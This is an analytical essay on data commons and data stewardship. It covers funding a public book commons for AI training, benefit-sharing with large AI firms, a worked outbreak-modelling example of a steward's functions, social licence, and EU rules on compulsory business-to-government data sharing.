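Computing is easier to fund than staff. Keller thinks Europe's publicly supported AI computing centres might do the one-off processing almost free in return for access to the results. They can't cover permanent staff, though, and he leaves the source of that money to a later business plan. A Challenge award would roughly pay for the pilot but would keep the full service going for only a couple of months, so a commons on this scale would need other funding after the prize money ran out.

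AI developers are the companies most able to pay, and Keller called their support essential in his 2025 outline. He suggested sponsorship, or a levy on commercial AI systems that use public information. But a company has little reason to pay for a dataset it can download for free.

### Whether the large firms benefit anyway

The European plan changed on this point. In 2025 Keller proposed "conditional openness", under which non-commercial users would get the books free, while companies might have to register, state their purpose and pay. When he consulted libraries, some wanted conditions like these. Others would hardly consider taking part unless everyone had unrestricted access, because the books belong to the public. The 2026 plan therefore starts with no restrictions. It would add them later only if libraries with significant collections made them a condition of contributing.

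Open Future supports its case for the commons with an internal Anthropic document from 2024, made public through a copyright lawsuit. In it, Anthropic rated books as the most valuable kind of written training data. About 90 percent of the books it was buying were English-language fiction, and it believed that libraries held most of what it couldn't buy. This is good evidence both that the collection would be useful and that a large AI company would be among the first to download it.

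Opening the books would still narrow the gap between Google and others in access to training data. Google is the only organisation with structured access to the whole collection it scanned, and its contracts typically stop libraries from releasing their copies in bulk for 15 years. Keller expects Google to cut this to ten years, which would free at least two million volumes. A university laboratory could then train on books that only Google can now use in bulk, though it would still have far fewer computers to train on. Nick Vincent, a computer scientist who studies data and bargaining power, warns that open sharing may sometimes do more for private companies with greater computing power than for non-profits or public AI projects.

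The GovLab wants data commons to make underserved populations visible in AI systems. If OpenAI trains on Polish novels or Chichewa recordings from a commons, its models should serve Polish and Chichewa speakers better, which would meet that aim. But Verhulst also wants commons to reduce data asymmetry, and OpenAI's use of the data could increase its lead over smaller developers. The two aims conflict whenever the largest company is also best placed to use the data.

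Gated access is the most direct response. INSIGHT has a strong version, in which researchers analyse the eye images inside a secure system. Keller found that contracts could handle simpler conditions, such as registration or a ban on commercial use, but concluded that limits on access can't reliably stop a user from passing the data on. Preventing that would require users to work on the commons' own computer system, which would be expensive to build for the few libraries that want it.

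Another option is a licence that requires something in return. "Share-alike" licences let people adapt a work if they release the result on the same terms. Tarkowski and Warso doubt that this obligation extends to a model trained on the work. A copyright licence also applies only where the user needs permission. EU law lets developers train on works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out, and nobody needs permission to copy a book whose copyright has expired.

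Creative Commons has tried a softer approach with preference signals, which Verhulst has welcomed. Its *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) called for creators and data stewards to take an active part in how AI uses shared knowledge. In *A New Social Contract for AI*, Verhulst describes the signals as, for now, a form of "soft governance", which developers can ignore.

Benefit-sharing can work without excluding anyone. Wikipedia's text is free, but the Wikimedia Foundation sells large companies a more convenient feed of it through Wikimedia Enterprise. This works when customers value convenience and the seller keeps improving the service. Keller's levy would go further, because companies would pay whether or not they had signed up to a commons, but it would need legislation.

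In their paper for the think tank Open Future, Tarkowski and Warso centre their model on this problem. They start from what Open Future calls the "paradox of open", the idea that sharing freely can either weaken or strengthen concentrated power. Their six principles cover openness with necessary limits, documentation, respect for contributors' choices, protection of the commons, data quality, and control by a trusted institution with its community. Under the protection principle, companies that profit from shared data must give something back.

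The two approaches have much in common, and Tarkowski and Warso thank Verhulst for his feedback. But the Blueprint is mainly a procedure for participants to agree on their own terms, while the Open Future model specifies some of what those terms should achieve. Open Future's own book project shows how hard the model is to apply, since the project's first phase would require nothing of the companies that download the books.

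Malawi Voice might have more bargaining power than the European libraries, because nobody else will have its recordings. NYU Steinhardt's *Data Commons* mentions "clear benefit-sharing" as part of the plan. But the project has also committed to both community control and "open data for public benefit", and one of its partners, Common Voice, is known for sharing recordings openly. The team hasn't said publicly whether a company could train a commercial product on Malawian callers' voices, or what it would owe the callers.

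## Data stewards and the consent of communities

A data commons needs somebody to answer requests, including awkward ones, such as when a company asks to train a model on Malawian callers' voices. Most organisations that hold data employ lawyers and security staff who can refuse a request, but few employ anyone whose job is to help a good one succeed.

In *Misuse versus Missed use* (2024), Verhulst and Richard Benjamins, a specialist in responsible AI, argue that preventing harm from the misuse of data addresses only half the problem. The other half is "missed use", the loss when data that could have helped is never used. They were writing after the White House budget office told US federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers within 60 days. They thought an officer who only prevented harm would be doing part of the job, and suggested borrowing from the role of "chief data steward", who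 also looks for worthwhile uses.

Institutions worry more about misusing data than about failing to share it, because the harm from misuse is easier to see. If a hospital leaks patient records, the leak has identifiable victims and will probably attract a regulator and the press. But when a hospital declines to share records that would have exposed a dangerous drug, the patients who suffer never learn that it could have helped. In *The Case for Strategic Data Stewardship* (2026), Verhulst writes that organisations often keep data to themselves even when the law allows sharing, because "no function is explicitly responsible" for making it happen.

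It is hard to hold anyone accountable for missed use, though. Nobody can count the discoveries that didn't happen, and a refusal that looks overcautious from outside may have been right. A steward judged by the number of datasets shared would have a reason to approve bad requests.

### What a steward adds

Verhulst's 2026 paper distinguishes between data governance, traditional stewardship and strategic stewardship. In a phone company, for example, data governance sets the rules for who may see customers' location records, for what purposes and with what safeguards. Traditional stewards maintain the records by checking the coordinates of each mast, documenting what the columns mean and settling disagreements between departments. Strategic stewards start with a question that someone outside the company needs answered, and work out whether the records could help on terms that customers and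 regulators would accept.

Many people already have the job title "data steward", but they mostly do the traditional work. Even a coordinating steward, who covers a whole division, mainly gets different parts of the same organisation to follow the same standards. Verhulst wants strategic stewards to have repeatable procedures and lasting funding, so that they don't have to work out a new process for each request. They would work within the rules, and he says explicitly that he isn't calling for deregulation.

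In 2025 Verhulst distinguished four senses of stewardship, as a set of skills, a role inside an organisation, an intermediary between organisations, and a set of principles. A phone company could train its analysts to negotiate sharing agreements, hire a steward, work through an independent body, or adopt principles without hiring anyone. The choice affects whose interests come first. An in-house steward knows the data and the people who control it, but the company pays their salary. An independent body can be more even-handed, but it must first persuade the company to give it access.

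Verhulst also distinguishes stewards from chief data officers, who usually manage data for their own organisation's benefit. The distinction is less clear in practice. Zahuranec and colleagues report that in July 2025 The GovLab ran a stewardship bootcamp in Maryland for the state's chief data officers. One person can do both jobs, but will probably put the employer's needs first when time is short.

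### An outbreak model, step by step

Verhulst's Data Stewardship Canvas, a planning tool, divides a data steward's work into seven functions. These would apply, for example, if a health agency dealing with a measles outbreak asked a phone company for mobility data to model where infections would spread next.

The steward begins with *purpose and problem definition*. The agency first emails a vague request for "location data". On a phone call, the steward learns that every Monday the agency has to choose which of thirty districts get extra vaccination teams. For that it needs only daily counts of journeys between districts, so nobody has to see an individual's movements. Without the call, the company might have found the request alarming and refused it, or handed over far more data than the model needed.

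*Data assessment and readiness* comes next. The company's data covers only its own customers. Suppose it serves 40 percent of people nationally but 20 percent in the countryside. If it records 100 journeys out of a rural district, the true number is about 500, but an analyst who scales up using the national share will get 250. The model would underestimate how fast measles spreads from rural areas. The data also misses most young children, who are especially vulnerable to measles, because they don't have phones.

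*Stakeholder and partner engagement* means talking to clinics, the privacy regulator and residents. In one border district, many residents are migrants who fear that the immigration police will get the counts. A steward who consults only national charities may not learn of this fear until newspapers report it.

Under *risk, ethics and protection*, the steward has to handle counts small enough to identify people. If three phones travel from a hamlet to a clinic every Tuesday, the neighbours can guess whose they are. The company could withhold every count below 15, but that would hide the least-travelled rural routes, along which measles may be reaching unvaccinated villages. Every threshold involves this trade-off, so someone has to choose one and record the reasons.

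For *access design and governance*, the company could run the agency's program on its own computers and release only the daily table. The contract would specify the purpose, set an end date and forbid passing anything to the police. It should also specify whether the agency may keep the finished model, a term that is easy to forget.

A technically excellent project can still achieve nothing if it fails at *value realisation and action*. If the company sends a summary every Tuesday and the agency assigns its teams on Mondays, for example, every forecast is six days old when the agency acts on it.

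The last function is *learning and adaptation*. After two months, the steward compares the forecasts with the actual cases and with the forecasts of a simpler model that uses only the previous week's case numbers. If the phone data didn't improve the forecasts, the company should stop supplying it.

A compliance department that checked only whether the sharing was lawful would miss both the scaling error and the Monday problem, which is a good argument for the Canvas. But the steward also needs the company's engineers to produce the table and its lawyers to sign the contract, and the Canvas lists the steward's functions without saying what powers the steward has. Verhulst says organisations may care less about job titles than about whether these functions are performed. That is sensible for a small charity, but a large company that divides the seven functions among seven busy departments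 could easily recreate the original problem, in which nobody is responsible for the result.

### Social licence

The phone company's customers accepted its terms when they signed up, but few expected their data to be used for an outbreak model. Asking each of them for consent again would be slow. Individual consent also works poorly for data about groups, because someone who refuses can still be affected if the model labels their district high-risk.

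Verhulst, Zable and colleagues (2025), in *Reimagining Data Governance for AI*, propose going beyond legal permission to seek a "social licence", which means that the people concerned accept a particular re-use of the data. The report, written with the French development agency, focuses on low- and middle-income countries. AI developers increasingly rely on data from these countries, but the people the data describes often have little say and little recourse if something goes wrong.

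The process starts with a community's preferences. IDSD's *A Facilitator's Guide to Establishing a Social License for Data Reuse*, a follow-up to the report, helps organisers run sessions in which people discuss acceptable uses, safeguards and red lines. In the invented case, residents might accept the use of district counts to plan vaccinations until the outbreak ends, provided that the police never see the counts.

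The organisers then turn these preferences into written terms, using the report's questionnaire and adaptable contract clauses. The preference "No police" might become a ban on passing the data on, a right to inspect the agency's logs and a penalty for breaking the ban.

Enforcing the licence is harder, because the agency and the phone company sign it, and in many legal systems residents who didn't sign can't sue over it unless it gives them that right. A residents' committee could have its own power to suspend the data supply, or a regulator could step in. Without a safeguard like these, the licence depends on the goodwill of the agency and the company.

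It is also unclear who the community is. A village can hold a meeting, but a phone company's customers may have nothing else in common. If most of them approve of the outbreak model and the migrants in the border district don't, the majority has accepted a risk that falls on the migrants. Field Reid and Modhvadia (2024) warn in *Participatory and inclusive data stewardship*, a review for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that more participation doesn't necessarily give people more power. Some schemes depend on volunteers to donate their data but give them little control over its use.

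A social licence, unlike a consent form, is meant to change as circumstances do. Those changes are much harder to act on once a model has been trained on the data. If residents withdraw their permission from the outbreak model, the agency can probably refit it without the phone data in an afternoon, because the model is small. Retraining a large language model after every objection would be far too expensive, and if the developer has published the model, nobody can recall the copies.

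Before training starts, communities therefore need to agree terms for the model as well as the data, including whether the developer may publish the model and whether the next version must leave out any data they have withdrawn. Where possible, they could permit only retrieval of their data, which they can still cut off later.

Social licensing remains largely untried in this form. Zahuranec and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that it still needed pilots, training, better oversight and stronger institutional support.

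### Courses, a standard and not much evidence

Stewardship training is further along. The GovLab announced its first executive course in November 2020, and by December 2025 the alumni community had more than 180 members, according to Data Stewards, the programme's website. The courses are small: 21 people from Swiss public bodies, companies and civil society took a five-day course in May 2025, and 23 people took a month-long course in Milan in 2026 that covered the whole Canvas.

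Canada has a national standard for responsible data stewardship, CAN/CIOSC 100-7. Verhulst says it includes the same core responsibilities as his own work: collaborating with outside partners, protecting people from harm, and making sure somebody acts on the findings. Employers can use such a standard to write a data steward's job description, but it can't require them to create the position.

None of this shows that stewards increase re-use. Verhulst's 2026 paper doesn't compare organisations with stewards to those without. Field Reid and Modhvadia left effectiveness to later research, and found too little evaluative evidence so far to say whether participatory stewardship would deliver value. A fair comparison would be difficult, because companies that appoint stewards were probably keener to share data to begin with. But stewards could publish how many requests they receive, how long each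 one takes and how many change a decision.

Verhulst acknowledges that ambiguity about the term, institutional inertia and cost all hinder data stewardship. The Ada Lovelace Institute's definition of stewardship requires participation and respect for people's rights, while some governments use the word mainly for schemes to speed up data sharing. Field Reid and Modhvadia describe the risk of "data stewardship washing", where an initiative calls itself stewardship without accepting any responsibility to the people affected.

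As for inertia, Verhulst and his collaborators published *Wanted: Data Stewards* in 2020, and in 2026 he still described the outward-looking role as "largely missing". Cost may explain part of this. The phone company would pay the steward's salary, but most of the benefit would go to the health agency and to people protected from measles. Training more stewards doesn't change the company's incentives.

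### Should the law make companies share?

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a professor of internet governance at Oxford, thinks it should. In *Why Data Should Be Shared* (2025), an essay for the IMF's magazine, he starts with Google's spellchecker, which learned from billions of users' typing errors. No rival had as many to learn from. A better product attracts more users, who generate more data, which improves the product again. He argues that AI strengthens this loop.

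He then considers the alternatives. Breaking up a dominant company leaves the loop intact, so another company takes its place. Giving individuals control of their data fails because managing permissions takes each person time, while most of the benefit is collective. Ownership rights would require negotiating licences, which large companies can afford more easily than start-ups. A legal duty to give access avoids that negotiation and rewards whoever has the best idea for using data rather than whoever collected the most.

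His point about individual control also raises a problem for social licensing. A community decision saves each person from managing their own permissions, but some people still have to spend their own time in meetings.

Mayer-Schönberger's precedents only partly support his conclusion. Governments chose to open the GPS and Galileo positioning signals, so these cases show that free data can create an industry, but they don't show that compulsion works. AT&T's antitrust settlement in the 1950s did involve compulsion, since it let American firms use the company's transistor patents for free, but patents don't expose personal information. The recent antitrust case in which Google had to give competitors access to data is a closer precedent. He recommends mandates especially for non-personal data, which leaves out much of the data health researchers want. His main concern is also competition,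 whereas Verhulst's is public benefit, and rules that help competing search engines won't necessarily help epidemiologists.

Chapter V of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, requires companies to supply data to public bodies that show an "exceptional need" for it. In a public emergency, the data can include personal data, with safeguards, and all but small firms must provide it free of charge. The health agency in the invented case could probably use this rule if the outbreak counted as an emergency.

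For other public-interest tasks the conditions are much tighter. The law must already assign the task to the public body. The body can request only non-personal data, and only after exhausting its other options, which normally include offering to buy the data at market rates. For data it obtains by request, it pays the company's costs plus a reasonable margin. Small firms are exempt. A public body may pass the data to non-profit researchers, but not to organisations that a company influences enough to get preferential access to the results.

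In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to remove the non-emergency route as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. Verhulst objected the following month in *Is this the end of Business-to-Government (B2G) sharing?*, calling what remained an "emergency button". The Commission expected the change to save companies €20 million, a small sum across the whole EU. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) complained that the Commission hadn't first worked out why uptake of existing data-sharing schemes was so low.

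The proposal isn't law yet, so both routes still exist. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, found that the member states' summer 2026 draft also limited compulsory access almost entirely to emergencies and recovery from them. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and any part of the text could still change in the negotiations that follow.

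In response to the narrower law, Verhulst proposes data stewards, who would keep inventories of data and prepare it in advance so that a company could respond quickly to emergency requests. Handling those requests well would also build enough trust for the stewards to negotiate voluntary sharing for slower problems such as transport and climate planning.

His argument about emergencies is convincing, but he overstates it by calling a stewardship function the "only mechanism" that could make compliance work. A well-organised legal team with a good list of datasets might manage. His argument about voluntary sharing has less evidence behind it. Companies do sometimes share data willingly. After the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, for example, the mobile operator Ncell worked with the non-profit Flowminder to analyse its call records. But the EU expert group on which Verhulst sat found that few such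 partnerships lasted. In June 2026, he and Daniela Paolotti still called access to data such as mobility records a critical gap in preparing for outbreaks.

Compulsion and stewardship work better together. A legal duty gives the phone company a reason to answer the health agency, which a steward without authority lacks. But a steward is still needed to recognise that the agency needs journey counts instead of raw traces, or that rural customers are under-represented. Verhulst seems to accept this, since he regrets the narrowing of the law and the expert group had recommended recognised stewards alongside national structures for sharing.

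The same package would make it easier for AI developers to use personal data. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the member states want to let companies train AI on this data without consent where they have a "legitimate interest", but people could still object. Many developers already rely on this argument, and the change would give it a firmer legal basis. If this provision and the limits on government access both pass, a company could train a model on Europeans' personal data without their consent, while a health agency preparing for an outbreak that hasn't started would have to buy the phone company's data or hope the company shares it voluntarily.
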